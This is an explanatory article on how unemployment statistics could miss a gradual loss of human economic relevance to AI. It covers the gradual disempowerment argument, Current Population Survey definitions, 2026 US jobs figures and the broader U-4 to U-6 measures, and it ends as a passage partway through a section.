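# Measuring Declining Human Economic Relevance When Affected People Leave the Statistics

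## What does economic relevance mean, and whom do labor statistics count?

The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. The labor force consists of the people who have a job plus the people who are looking for one. When someone without a job stops looking, they no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labor force, so the unemployment rate goes down even though they still have no job.

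This quirk matters much more if artificial intelligence (AI) gradually makes human work unnecessary. Some people would lose a job, search for a while and stop. Others would leave school and never start looking. Some might stop answering the government's surveys, or end up in places the surveys don't cover. An economy could come to need far fewer of its people while its unemployment rate stayed low. We need to define this change before we can find indicators that would still detect it, because "needing people" is vague and easily confused with jobs, wages, welfare and political influence.

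### Why it would matter if an economy stopped needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the worry its current form and the name "gradual disempowerment" in January 2025. A version appeared that year at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover, but this one involves no takeover and doesn't require any AI system to plot anything.

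Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Even without goodwill, a firm that needs skilled staff has to pay them enough to stay, and a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to build schools and keep its workers healthy. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human labor and judgment in one task after another, each organization that switches acts sensibly from its own point of view, but each switch slightly reduces the dependence that kept the whole system roughly in line with human interests. The researchers expect the losses to spread, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. They think the end state could be effectively irreversible.

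For the economy, they distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and may become much richer, but matter less and less to what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet basic needs such as food and shelter. Poverty statistics would pick up absolute disempowerment fairly quickly but would miss relative disempowerment, possibly for decades.

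In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful actors care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they affect whether the powerful keep their power, through votes or credible threats. AI that replaces labor removes the first reason. Drago and Laine compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government lives off oil or minerals and has little need to tax its citizens' work.

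*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the original paper, responds to the economic argument by saying that people may stop earning wages, but some will still own the data centers, land and shares. If AI systems earn no wages, all income flows to human owners, and if they do earn income, governments could tax it. Power would be heavily concentrated among a few humans, but humanity as a whole would still be in charge. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone loses control, but it is much less reassuring for people who own little and live by their work. They would depend on property rules and transfers that others must keep enforcing, and they could no longer fall back on a wage if those failed.

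Another complaint is that in these scenarios every change makes the next one worse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that they leave out conflict and collective resistance, which have redirected earlier technologies, and that the path could branch or reverse. That seems likely enough, but people who might strike or vote over the disappearance of work first have to notice it, and a low unemployment rate would tend to reassure them.

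### Two questions that define economic relevance

An economy's people are economically relevant to the extent that the economy would lose a lot of output if they stopped working, and that this loss depends on many of them.

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo writes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today. This is because people and machines currently multiply each other's contribution. In a textbook production function, output is K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is machines and buildings, L is labor, and the exponents are only illustrative. Halving the labor reduces output by 34%, and removing all of it reduces output to zero, however many machines there are.

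Restrepo then supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which in the model means that computers can do every kind of valuable work if they get enough computing power. Computing power itself keeps growing without limit. In the simplest version, where all work is essential to growth, output converges to

output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's stock of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is a constant that turns computing into output. The formula now adds its inputs instead of multiplying them, so if everyone stopped working, the economy would lose A × H, or H ÷ (Q + H) as a share of output. H is more or less fixed and Q keeps growing, so the share goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second, which puts all of humanity below 10^28, and that machines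 might in the very long run reach 10^54. A fuller version of the model leaves some inessential work to people, perhaps hospitality or live performance, but earnings from that work are also capped.

These are limit results, and they rest on strong premises about AGI and computing. They show what a loss of relevance would consist of and how much it can differ from a loss of income. In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Any group of workers could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Since the model assumes the economy is efficient, moving them there can't raise output, so they must already be adding at least that much where they are, and the market pays them for it. The proof fails if the zone would have to compete for land or energy, and it covers only total wages, so particular workers can still lose badly. Other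 models are more pessimistic. Drago and Laine point to one by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages plummet. Whichever model is right, wages are poor evidence of whether anyone would miss the work.

The number of people assumed to stop working matters, because almost any single worker could stop tomorrow without a visible effect on the national accounts. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses a similar observation against Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that a lone individual has near-zero bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI, yet societies rarely unite to exploit lone individuals. Checks and balances prevent this, and the post expects them to continue to do so.

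That may be right about exploitation, but the relevance Kulveit and colleagues fear losing is collective. A country needs its nurses as a group, though it could replace any one of them. Relevance therefore has to be a property of a population, and it matters how widely it is spread. Suppose two economies would both halt if all work stopped. One depends on a hundred million people in ordinary jobs. The other depends on fifty thousand technicians who maintain power stations and data centers, and everyone else could stay home permanently. The total output at risk is the same in both, so a more telling test is how many people could stop working before output fell noticeably, given time for the others to adjust. In the second economy, nearly everyone could. The time to adjust matters because a strike by air traffic controllers does enormous damage in a week but much less over the years it takes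 to train replacements.

Economic relevance is also distinct from welfare, since low relevance doesn't determine how well people live. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both took in slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither government depended much on its people's work for that money. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty. Two countries can't establish what usually happens, and Drago and Laine expect an outcome closer to Equatorial Guinea's by default.

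Economic relevance also doesn't determine how much political power people have. Retired people do little paid work but vote in large numbers, while mine workers in a dictatorship may be indispensable to the economy but have no say in how the country is governed. Kulveit and colleagues claim that relevance supports welfare and political power over the long run. Testing that claim requires measuring relevance separately from both.

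### How the official survey sorts people

Governments measure who worked last week and who tried to, but no statistical agency measures economic relevance. In the United States, the official rates come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey. The Census Bureau conducts the survey, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics computes the rates. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2015 explainer *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, the sample has about 60,000 eligible households with some 110,000 people. Interviewers ask what each person did during one particular week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. They never ask whether someone is unemployed, because a computer program assigns that category from the answers.

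The survey covers civilians aged 16 and over who do not live in institutions. That leaves out active-duty members of the armed forces, prisoners, and residents of places such as nursing homes. There is no upper age limit. Everyone in the covered population falls into exactly one of three groups, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* sets out:

- **Employed** people worked at least one hour for pay or profit in the survey week, or worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business, or had a job from which they were temporarily absent.
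- **Unemployed** people had no job, were available for work, and made at least one active effort to find a job in the four weeks up to the end of the survey week. People on temporary layoff who expect a recall also belong here, whether or not they searched.
- People **not in the labor force** are all the rest.

The one-hour rule makes "employed" a very broad category. It includes both someone who walked dogs for one paid hour and someone who spent sixty hours running a hospital. Work also takes priority over any other activity during the survey week. In one of the Bureau's invented examples, Avery loses a full-time job at a bookstore on Wednesday and spends Thursday and Friday applying for others. Avery still counts as employed because of the work done earlier that week. Housework and care for one's own family never count as work, however many hours they take, so "output" in these statistics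 means roughly what people produce for pay or profit.

People drop out of the unemployment count under the four-week rule, which requires an active effort to find work in the past four weeks. An active effort is one that could by itself lead to a job offer, such as sending an application, calling an employer or asking friends for leads. Reading job advertisements is passive and doesn't count, and neither does taking a training course. A bookkeeper whose firm has replaced her with software is therefore not counted as unemployed if all she does is take a course to learn another trade and look through job listings in the evening. She is classified as outside the labor force, as is a retired teacher of eighty or a graduate who has heard there are no openings and hasn't applied for any. Contrary to what many people assume, receiving unemployment benefits doesn't affect how a person is classified.

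Write E for the number of employed people, U for the unemployed and N for the whole covered population. The three headline rates are then:

- unemployment rate = U ÷ (E + U) × 100
- participation rate = (E + U) ÷ N × 100
- employment-population ratio = E ÷ N × 100

Of the unemployment rate, the participation rate and the employment-population ratio, only the unemployment rate excludes people outside the labor force (N) from its formula. With the rates written as fractions, the employment-population ratio equals the participation rate times (1 − the unemployment rate). The share of people at work can therefore fall a long way without a rise in the unemployment rate if participation falls.

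The group outside the labor force is also so large that a few million new arrivals don't stand out. For October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the covered population at 275.7 million, the labor force at 170.7 million and the number of employed people at 163.6 million. That leaves 7.1 million unemployed, a rate of 4.1%, and 105 million people who neither had a job nor met the test for seeking one, or about fifteen for every unemployed person. Most of these 105 million are students, retired people and people looking after a family. The Bureau does publish broader rates, U-4 to U-6, that add back some of those who want a job.

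### A hundred adults

A town of 100 adults can illustrate how the rates change. Suppose 60 of them work, 4 are looking for work and 36 do neither.

| | Employed | Seeking work | Neither | Covered population | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 4 | 36 | 100 | 6.25% | 64% | 60% |
| Five workers lose their jobs and don't search | 55 | 4 | 41 | 100 | 6.8% | 59% | 55% |
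| Two job seekers give up | 55 | 2 | 43 | 100 | 3.5% | 57% | 55% |
| Five people outside the labor force leave the covered population | 55 | 2 | 38 | 95 | 3.5% | 60% | 57.9% |

When the five workers lose their jobs and don't look for new ones, the unemployment rate rises slightly. None of them counts as unemployed, but the labor force shrinks from 64 to 59, so the same four job seekers make up a larger share of it. The rate then falls sharply when two of those four stop looking. By then the town has lost a twelfth of its jobs, but its unemployment rate has gone from 6.25% to 3.5%, which on its own would look like a boom. The employment-population ratio is the better guide at this point because it has fallen from 60% to 55%, in proportion to the jobs lost.

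Then five of the people who neither work nor look for work leave the covered population, perhaps because they go to prison, enter a nursing home or move abroad. The same 55 people are working, but the ratio rises to 57.9% because the population is smaller. Participation rises from 57% to 60%. Anyone who saw only the rates would conclude that the town was recovering.

People who leave the labor force are no longer counted in the unemployment rate, but they are still counted in the employment-population ratio. Those who leave the covered population are counted in neither.

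People can also stop answering the survey while still living in the town. The Bureau weights the responses it has to match independent population estimates by age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity and state, so people who answer stand in for similar people who don't. This works well if the two groups are equally likely to have jobs. After the two job seekers gave up, the town had 55 people working, 2 searching and 43 doing neither. If ten of those 43 stop responding, and they resemble their neighbors in every characteristic the weights take into account, the survey covers 90 people, 55 of whom work, and the weights scale those 90 up to represent 100. The published employment-population ratio would then be 61.1%, which is higher than before anyone lost a job.

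## How can unemployment fall while fewer people work?

In June and November 2026, the US unemployment rate fell even though one of the two official measures of employment also fell. In June the number of employed people fell by 507,000, while unemployment went from 4.3% to 4.2%. In November employers' payrolls shrank by 6,000, while unemployment went from 4.1% to 4.0%. The labor force also shrank, by 720,000 in June and 178,000 in November, and several commentators said unemployment had fallen for the wrong reason.

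The arithmetic was right, but it is much less clear that the economy needed fewer people. A change in the population estimates accounts for a good part of the apparent decline over the year, and the rest has several possible causes.

### The monthly path

The monthly jobs report combines two surveys. The unemployment and participation rates come from the CPS, and the payroll figures come from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The payroll survey leaves out most self-employed people and counts someone with two jobs twice, so payrolls and the number of people at work can move in different directions. In June, payrolls rose slightly while the number of people at work fell.

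The May to October figures below come from the June and October editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The November rates come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), which copies the Bureau's series. The November labor force is the October figure minus the 178,000 drop reported in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

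| 2026 | Labor force (millions) | Employed (millions) | Unemployed (millions) | Participation rate | Unemployment rate | Employment-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 170.1 | 162.8 | 7.3 | 61.8% | 4.3% | 59.2% |
| June | 169.4 | 162.3 | 7.1 | 61.5% | 4.2% | 59.0% |
| July | 169.1 | 162.2 | 6.9 | 61.4% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| August | 169.8 | 162.7 | 7.0 | 61.6% | 4.1% | 59.1% |
| September | 170.3 | 163.2 | 7.1 | 61.8% | 4.2% | 59.2% |
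| October | 170.7 | 163.6 | 7.1 | 61.9% | 4.1% | 59.3% |
| November | 170.5 | 163.6 | 6.9 | 61.8% | 4.0% | 59.3% |

The unemployment rate falls whenever the number of unemployed people shrinks by a larger percentage than the number of employed people. In June, employment fell by 0.3% and the number of unemployed people fell by 2.9%. There were about 22 employed people for every unemployed one, so a drop in the number of job seekers could outweigh a much larger loss of jobs. With 213,000 fewer job seekers, employment could have fallen by up to 4.7 million that month without raising the unemployment rate, if no one who lost a job looked for another.

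Participation fell to its low of 61.4% in July and then recovered. By October the labor force had more than made up its June loss and was 600,000 larger than in May.

Some of the apparent change may be sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in household employment as statistically significant only if it reaches about 650,000, and June's drop was smaller. The margin of error for a monthly change in the unemployment rate is about 0.3 percentage points, which is larger than any monthly change in the table. For payrolls, the threshold is 122,000, so a loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from no change.

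### What the identity adds

The rule that the employment-population ratio equals the participation rate times (1 − the unemployment rate) is an identity, which means that it holds whatever the figures are. To derive it from the numbers of employed people (E), unemployed people (U) and people in the covered population (N), multiply and divide by the labor force:

E ÷ N = [(E + U) ÷ N] × [E ÷ (E + U)]

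The first bracket is the participation rate, and the second is 1 minus the unemployment rate.

For October, with an extra digit, the identity gives an employment-population ratio of 0.6191 × (1 − 0.0414) = 0.593. For November, Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, put the unemployment rate at 4.03%, and 0.618 × (1 − 0.0403) is also 0.593. Participation fell by about 0.1 point, which lowered the ratio by roughly 0.1 point, and lower unemployment raised it by about 0.07 point. The share of people at work therefore hardly changed in November, while the share looking for work fell.

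The identity can also give a rough idea of how much unemployment lower participation might be hiding. Suppose that participation had stayed where it was a year earlier, and that everyone this adds to the labor force was looking for a job without finding one. Then

hypothetical unemployment rate = 1 − (employment-population ratio now ÷ participation rate then)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put participation at 62.5% in November 2025. At that participation rate, an employment-population ratio of 59.3% implies an unemployment rate of 1 − 59.3 ÷ 62.5, or 5.1%, more than a percentage point above the official 4.0%. (Rounding in the published rates can shift the result by a tenth or two of a point.) The difference amounts to almost two million more unemployed people.

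More than half of that gap is a statistical artifact. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*, an annual update of the population estimates lowered measured participation by 0.4 point and the employment-population ratio by 0.5 point, and the Bureau did not revise the earlier months to match. The Bureau first reported January's participation as 62.5%, then changed it to 62.1% a month later because of the update. If we subtract 0.4 point from the participation rate for November 2025, the hypothetical unemployment rate drops to about 4.5%.

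The same correction changes the employment-population ratio for November 2025 to about 59.1%, slightly below the 59.3% of November 2026. So the share of people at work did not fall over the year, and may have risen. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year, which is what the uncorrected figures show. Berger used the Bureau's experimental series, which applies the new estimates to earlier periods, and found that the labor force had grown by 337,000. Since the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, employment must have risen by more than a million.

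Even 4.5% overstates hidden unemployment, because it counts everyone missing from the labor force as a frustrated job seeker, including a nurse who retired at 67. After the correction, participation fell by about 0.3 percentage points over the year, less than the 0.4 points the Bureau of Labor Statistics requires before it calls a twelve-month change significant.

### Separating ageing from behavior

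Participation in June was the lowest since June 1976, excluding the pandemic, according to Ya Libnan's *Job seekers in US giving up* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. The population update alone makes that comparison shaky, and the two populations were also very different. In 1976 far fewer women had paid jobs, and the large generation born after the Second World War was young. By 2026 most of that generation had passed retirement age.

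Participation is high in the middle of life and low at both ends, so the national rate can fall when a population ages, even if people at every age behave exactly as before. To separate the two, we write the national rate as a weighted average:

participation rate = sum over age groups of (group's share of the population × group's participation rate)

Holding each group's share of the population fixed and changing only the groups' participation rates shows how much of a change in overall participation comes from behavior. The rest comes from the shifting shares. In this invented example, the population ages slightly and people aged 25 to 54 become a little less likely to participate.

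| Age group | Share before | Participation before | Share after | Participation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 15% | 56% | 15% | 56% |
| 25–54 | 50% | 84% | 48% | 83% |
| 55 and over | 35% | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| Everyone | 100% | 63.7% | 100% | 62.3% |

The national rate falls by 1.4 points. If each age group's share of the population had stayed the same, the new rates would have put it at 63.2%, so behavior explains 0.5 point of the fall and ageing the other 0.9. Someone who attributed the whole fall to behavior would overestimate how many people had changed theirs by a factor of nearly three.

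The main tables of the monthly jobs report split age only at 20, so they allow only a crude adjustment for age. Between June and October 2026, participation rose from 35.4% to 36.7% among teenagers and from 63.3% to 63.6% among people 20 and older. Nationally it rose by 0.37 point. If each group's share of the population had stayed at its June level, it would have risen by 0.35 point. Nearly all of the recovery therefore came from changes within the two groups, as expected, since a population barely ages in four months.

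Over several years, such a split would be badly misleading. The older group includes both thirty-year-olds and eighty-year-olds. If the share of eighty-year-olds slowly rises, the group's participation rate falls, and this wrongly appears as a change in behavior. Using age bands of about five years avoids most of this problem. Even then, "behavior" covers everything ageing doesn't explain, including illness, child care and a lack of openings as well as free choice.

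### Why economists look at ages 25 to 54

A simpler way to remove most of the effect of ageing is to look only at people aged 25 to 54, whom economists call prime-age workers. Most have finished their education and few have retired, so longer schooling or a wave of retirements doesn't change their rate much. Employ America's *Labor Market Recap January 2026* (2026) calls prime-age employment the organization's favorite measure of labor market health. In January it was 80.9%, the highest of the current economic cycle, and prime-age participation was the highest in nearly 25 years. Berger reported prime-age employment of 80.7% in November.

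These figures are hard to reconcile with a broad loss of work. If AI or anything else had pushed large numbers of mid-career Americans out of employment by late 2026, the prime-age ratio should have fallen, whether or not those people looked for new jobs.

But the prime-age range leaves out people at both ends of working life, where a decline in the need for labor could easily begin. An employer that needs fewer people can stop recruiting before it dismisses anyone, which first affects school leavers and graduates in their late teens and early twenties. A 22-year-old graduate who never finds a first job won't affect the prime-age figures for three years. The headline tables don't help much either, because they group 22-year-olds with all older adults.

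Early retirement is just as easy to miss. A bookkeeper who loses her job at 58, finds nothing comparable and begins drawing on her savings may well describe herself as retired. She is too old to be counted in the prime-age ratio, and the overall participation rate does not distinguish her from someone who had long planned to retire at 58.

### Explanations for the exits

Retirement is the most obvious explanation for weak labor force participation in 2026. Mike Reid, an economist at RBC, told CNBC that the people who left the labor force in June might have retired, but could also be job seekers who gave up. Dan North, an economist at Allianz, doubted that retirement was the cause, because prime-age participation fell 0.6 point that month, to 83.3%. The arithmetic supports him, since people aged 25 to 54 make up a little under half of the population the rate covers. Their decline alone would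 lower the national rate by almost 0.3 point, which is all of June's fall. Retirement can't explain that month, although it could still explain a slow decline over several years.

Bank of America analysts argued in August 2026 that wealthy older people were leaving work by choice. The decomposition can distinguish this from ordinary ageing. If people retire at the usual ages but there are more old people, each age group's share of the population changes while the participation rate at each age stays the same. If rising wealth lets people stop earlier, participation falls at a given age, such as 60, and it should fall most among those who own a lot of shares or property. An equal fall among people with few assets would suggest that something other than wealth had pushed them out.

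Employers who depend on experienced staff will try to replace those who leave, and raise pay if they can't. If employers instead leave the jobs unfilled and output doesn't fall, the economy didn't need those workers much, even if they left willingly.

**Low immigration** has a larger effect on the number of jobs than on the participation rate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026) puts net migration in 2026 between −890,000 and −340,000. At the midpoint of that range, the total US population would decline. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade*, 75% to 80% of immigrants are between 20 and 64. Fewer arrivals therefore make the population older on average, and the loss appears as ageing in the decomposition.

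Emigration has only a small effect on the participation rate, because a worker who leaves the country disappears from both the labor force and the population. If half a million members of the labor force had left in October, participation would have fallen by about 0.07 percentage point. Immigration is therefore a poor explanation for a drop of 0.3 point in a month, though it explains slow job growth well.

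Lower immigration has changed how economists judge payroll figures. *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, by Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, defines break-even employment growth as the number of net new jobs a month that would keep the unemployment rate constant. Axios reported a Federal Reserve analysis in which that number had dropped close to zero (*Rock-bottom immigration rates leave mark on U.S. economy*, 2026). Payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month from September to November, and the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that this was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

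A weakness of this benchmark is that it falls when people leave the labor force. In October the covered population grew by 128,000. If participation and unemployment stay constant, about 59% of the newcomers need jobs, or 76,000 a month. If participation instead falls by 0.02 percentage points a month, about a quarter of a point a year, the requirement drops to about 23,000. The calculation is the same whether people have happily retired or given up looking for work. If demand for workers kept shrinking and people kept leaving the labor force, job growth could therefore keep meeting a lower and lower break-even number, and every jobs report would look adequate.

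The remaining possible explanation is weak hiring. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, describes the economy as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" state. Employers dismiss few people, so unemployment stays low, but people who are out of work face a long search and may give up.

Neither retirement nor wealth would explain the fall in participation among some groups. In Demos' *Unemployment Is Down*, Daniella Zessoules describes a sharp drop in Black women's participation in the spring and summer, and cites an analysis in which participation among Black mothers of children under five fell by 11.5 percentage points in three months. Monthly estimates for such small groups are very noisy, and participation among Black women aged 20 and over had partly recovered by October. But mothers of small children are not retiring, and child care costs or the loss of particular jobs seem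 likelier causes.

In June, the number of people outside the labor force rose by 832,000, but the number of them who wanted a job stayed at about 6.0 million. This is evidence that weak hiring wasn't the main reason people left the labor force, because those who had reluctantly given up looking would still want a job and should have increased the second number.

### Full employment or hidden weakness

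Rainey collected economists' sharply different reactions to the November report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong". He argued that nearly everyone who wants to work already has a job, so payrolls can't grow much, and employers are competing for a shrinking labor force. Long called it "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring. In *A weakening labor market*, Gould emphasized the workers who left the labor force and the employment-population ratio, which hadn't moved.

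Berger thinks both camps read too much into one month. In his view, the job market is slowly improving, and low population growth and ordinary sampling noise will sometimes produce a negative payroll number.

Wages are the best place to look for a labor shortage, since employers who can't find staff have to offer more. Weinberg's account of a shortage fits the wage data badly. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% in the year to November 2026, down from 3.9% a year earlier. Inflation was about 3.7%, so real pay fell. Pay growth picked up a little in the latest three months, to an annual pace of about 3.65%, but that was still no faster than inflation.

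The prime-age (25 to 54) employment rate has stayed within a fraction of a percentage point of its high, which would be hard to explain if hidden weakness in the labor market were widespread. Such weakness is more plausible among people under 25 or over 54, and employment rates for narrow age bands within those groups would test for it directly.

Data on how long people have been unemployed are ambiguous. The median rose to 12.2 weeks in November, a five-year high, which seems to support Long. Berger replies that the number of people unemployed for 15 weeks or longer has barely changed over the past year. Short-term unemployment has fallen, which raises the median among those who remain. The arithmetic is sound, but the starting month matters, since the number out of work for at least 27 weeks grew by 286,000 in the year to June. It also doesn't show whether short-term unemployment fell because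 people found work or because they stopped looking.

The Census Bureau interviews many of the same households in consecutive months, so its data can show how many unemployed people took jobs and how many left the labor force. At full employment, the chance that a job seeker finds work within a month should be high or rising. If the job market is weak despite low unemployment, that chance should be falling while more job seekers give up. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, suggested that the economy may instead be settling into slow job growth while higher productivity supplies more of its output. In that case, the decline need not involve many people losing jobs, and it would show up mainly in job seekers' chances of finding work.

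## Do broader unemployment measures find the people who stop looking?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six unemployment rates, U-1 to U-6. The official rate is U-3, while U-4, U-5 and U-6 also count some people who have stopped looking for work. U-6, which commentators sometimes call the "real" unemployment rate, was 7.9% in October 2026, almost twice the official 4.1%. About three-quarters of the difference comes from people who have jobs. U-6 adds only 1.6 million of the 105 million people outside the labor force.

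### How U-4, U-5 and U-6 work

The broader rates depend on two groups, one of which is part of the other. People are *marginally attached* to the labor force if they have no job, want one, could take one now, and have looked for work in the past 12 months but not in the past four weeks. *Discouraged workers* are the marginally attached people who stopped looking for a job-market reason, such as believing there are no jobs for them. A marginally attached bookkeeper counts as discouraged if she stopped looking because nobody answered her applications, but not if she stopped because she had no transport.

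Write U for unemployed people, L for the labor force, D for discouraged workers and M for all marginally attached people, including the discouraged. P stands for people who want full-time work but have a part-time schedule because their employer cut their hours or they couldn't find a full-time job. Then:

- U-4 = (U + D) ÷ (L + D) × 100
- U-5 = (U + M) ÷ (L + M) × 100
- U-6 = (U + M + P) ÷ (L + M) × 100

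D and M appear in the denominators because these people are outside the labor force and have to be added to it. P doesn't, because part-time workers are already in L. The October figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics give:

| | People in the numerator (thousands) | People in the denominator (thousands) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-3 | 7,068 | 170,683 | 4.1% |
| U-4 | 7,068 + 448 = 7,516 | 171,131 | 4.4% |
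| U-5 | 7,068 + 1,639 = 8,707 | 172,322 | 5.1% |
| U-6 | 8,707 + 4,840 = 13,547 | 172,322 | 7.9% |

Adding everyone who is marginally attached raises the rate by 0.9 percentage point, and adding part-time workers who want full-time jobs raises it by another 2.8. These part-time workers also cause much of U-6's movement from month to month. Between September and October, U-6 rose from 7.6% to 7.9% although U-3 fell, mainly because the number of these workers grew by 339,000. Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) reported that this group then shrank by 8% in a month, which more than reversed the increase. U-6 can therefore show employers cutting hours before they cut jobs, but it is a poor measure of how many people have stopped looking for work.

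### Where each measure stops counting

A person who loses a job and stops looking for another drops out of these measures in stages. The table shows where someone would appear if they have no job, are available for work and are not on temporary layoff.

| Person's situation | U-3 | U-5 and U-6 | Outside the labor force and wants a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job two weeks ago | Yes | Yes | No |
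| Wants a job, last searched three months ago | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wants a job, last searched 13 months ago | No | No | Yes |
| Wants a job, has never searched | No | No | Yes |
| No longer says they want a job | No | No | No |

The 12-month limit makes a gradual change much harder to detect. If a steady number of people gave up looking each month, the marginally attached group would grow for a year and then level off, because as many people would pass the limit each month as joined the group. The total number who had given up would keep rising.

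People who never enter the labor force are even harder to detect. A graduate who wants a job but has never looked for one doesn't count as marginally attached, because that category requires a search in the past year. If young people decided that looking for work was pointless before they ever tried, none of the six rates would include them.

The Bureau also counts everyone outside the labor force who currently wants a job, regardless of when they last looked or whether they could start now. There were 6.0 million of them in October, so about 4.4 million people said they wanted a job but appeared in none of the unemployment rates. Adding all 6.0 million to both the unemployed and the labor force would give a rate of 7.4%, or 10.1% with the involuntary part-time workers. A similar "Full Count" from the National Jobs for All Network, a campaign group, put unemployment at 10.9% in November 2025,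 when the official rate was 4.6% (cited in Dollars & Sense's *Jobs, Factories, and Inequalities*).

The other 99 million people outside the labor force say they don't want a job. Most presumably mean it, but their answer depends on which jobs they have in mind. A translator whose profession has disappeared may no longer want a job if the only ones available pay half as much. Someone who badly wanted work in the first year may also have got used to life without it by the third, living on a partner's income and looking after children. The number of people who want a job could therefore fall during a long decline in the need for labor.

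None of these measures suggests that a hidden group was growing in 2026. According to *Total Unemployed, Plus All Persons Marginally Attached to the Labor Force* (2026), from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, U-6 was 8.7% in November 2025. It had fallen by 0.8 point by October 2026. Over the same period, the number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job barely changed from 6.1 million, and the marginally attached group shrank from 1.8 million to 1.6 million.

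But these measures also barely changed when people did leave. From June to October, the participation rate dipped and then rose by half a point, while the difference between U-5 and U-3 stayed between 0.8 and 1.0 point. The number of people outside the labor force fell by 639,000 between August and October, and the marginally attached accounted for only 65,000 of that decline. Most of the net movement into the labor force must have come from people U-5 had never included. U-5 could miss a large movement out of the labor force in the same way.

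### Why job search became the test

The search requirement is older than any economic theory that would justify it. David Card's *Origins of the Unemployment Rate: The Lasting Legacy of Measurement without Theory* (2011) traces its history. Earlier American censuses asked people for their usual occupation, so an out-of-work carpenter was recorded as a carpenter. In the late 1930s, researchers at the Census Bureau and the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that gave jobs to the unemployed, began to classify people by what they were doing at the time. They counted people as unemployed if they had no work and were actively looking for it. The government tried this definition in a check on its 1937 census of unemployment, then used it in the monthly survey that became the CPS.

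The early survey made an exception for people who volunteered that they hadn't searched because they believed there was no work for them, and counted them as unemployed. Interviewers didn't ask about this, so two people in the same position could end up in different categories if only one of them mentioned it. After press accusations that the unemployment figures were exaggerated, the president appointed a committee under the economist Robert A. Gordon. In 1962 it recommended firmer criteria and a separate count of people who wanted work but weren't looking. The Bureau adopted the four-week search rule in 1967 and began to publish figures on discouraged workers.

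The argument returned in the 1970s, when unemployment was high and federal money for local areas depended on the figures. A national commission led by the economist Sar Levitan considered whether to count discouraged workers as unemployed, and in its 1979 report, *Counting the Labor Force*, a majority decided against it. The commission also thought the definition of discouraged workers was too subjective, because it relied on what people wanted and believed and required no evidence that they had ever tried to find work.

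The 1994 redesign of the CPS addressed that complaint. To be counted as discouraged, a person now had to be available for work and have searched within the past year. This change in definition alone cut the number of discouraged workers by about half, so any chart that shows them as an unbroken series through 1994 is misleading.

The best argument for the search test is that it relies on what people do. An interviewer can ask what a person did to find work and check the answer against a list, and statisticians can use the same list in different years and countries. Saying you want a job takes no effort, and survey answers about it can change from one month to the next. International standards also use the search test. The 1982 version let countries relax it where people don't usually find work by applying for it, but the 2013 revision dropped that option and put people who are available but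 not searching in a separate category. People who apply for jobs also compete with other applicants and help hold wages down, so a central bank that wants to know how much competition there is for jobs has good reason to care about search.

People look for work only if they think it's worth the effort. Say a month of applications costs someone $300 in time and expenses, and finding a job would be worth $6,000 to them. Searching is worthwhile if the chance of success in that month is above 300 ÷ 6,000, or 5%. If AI reduces the chance from 20% to 10%, this person keeps looking, stays unemployed for longer and pushes the unemployment rate up. If it falls to 4%, they stop looking and no longer count as unemployed, so the rate comes back down. The official rate may therefore capture a moderate loss of demand for someone's work better than a severe one.

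### Do people who don't search behave differently?

Economists have tried to settle where to draw the line between job seekers and people outside the labor force by comparing each group's chance of moving into work. The distinction carries little information unless those chances differ.

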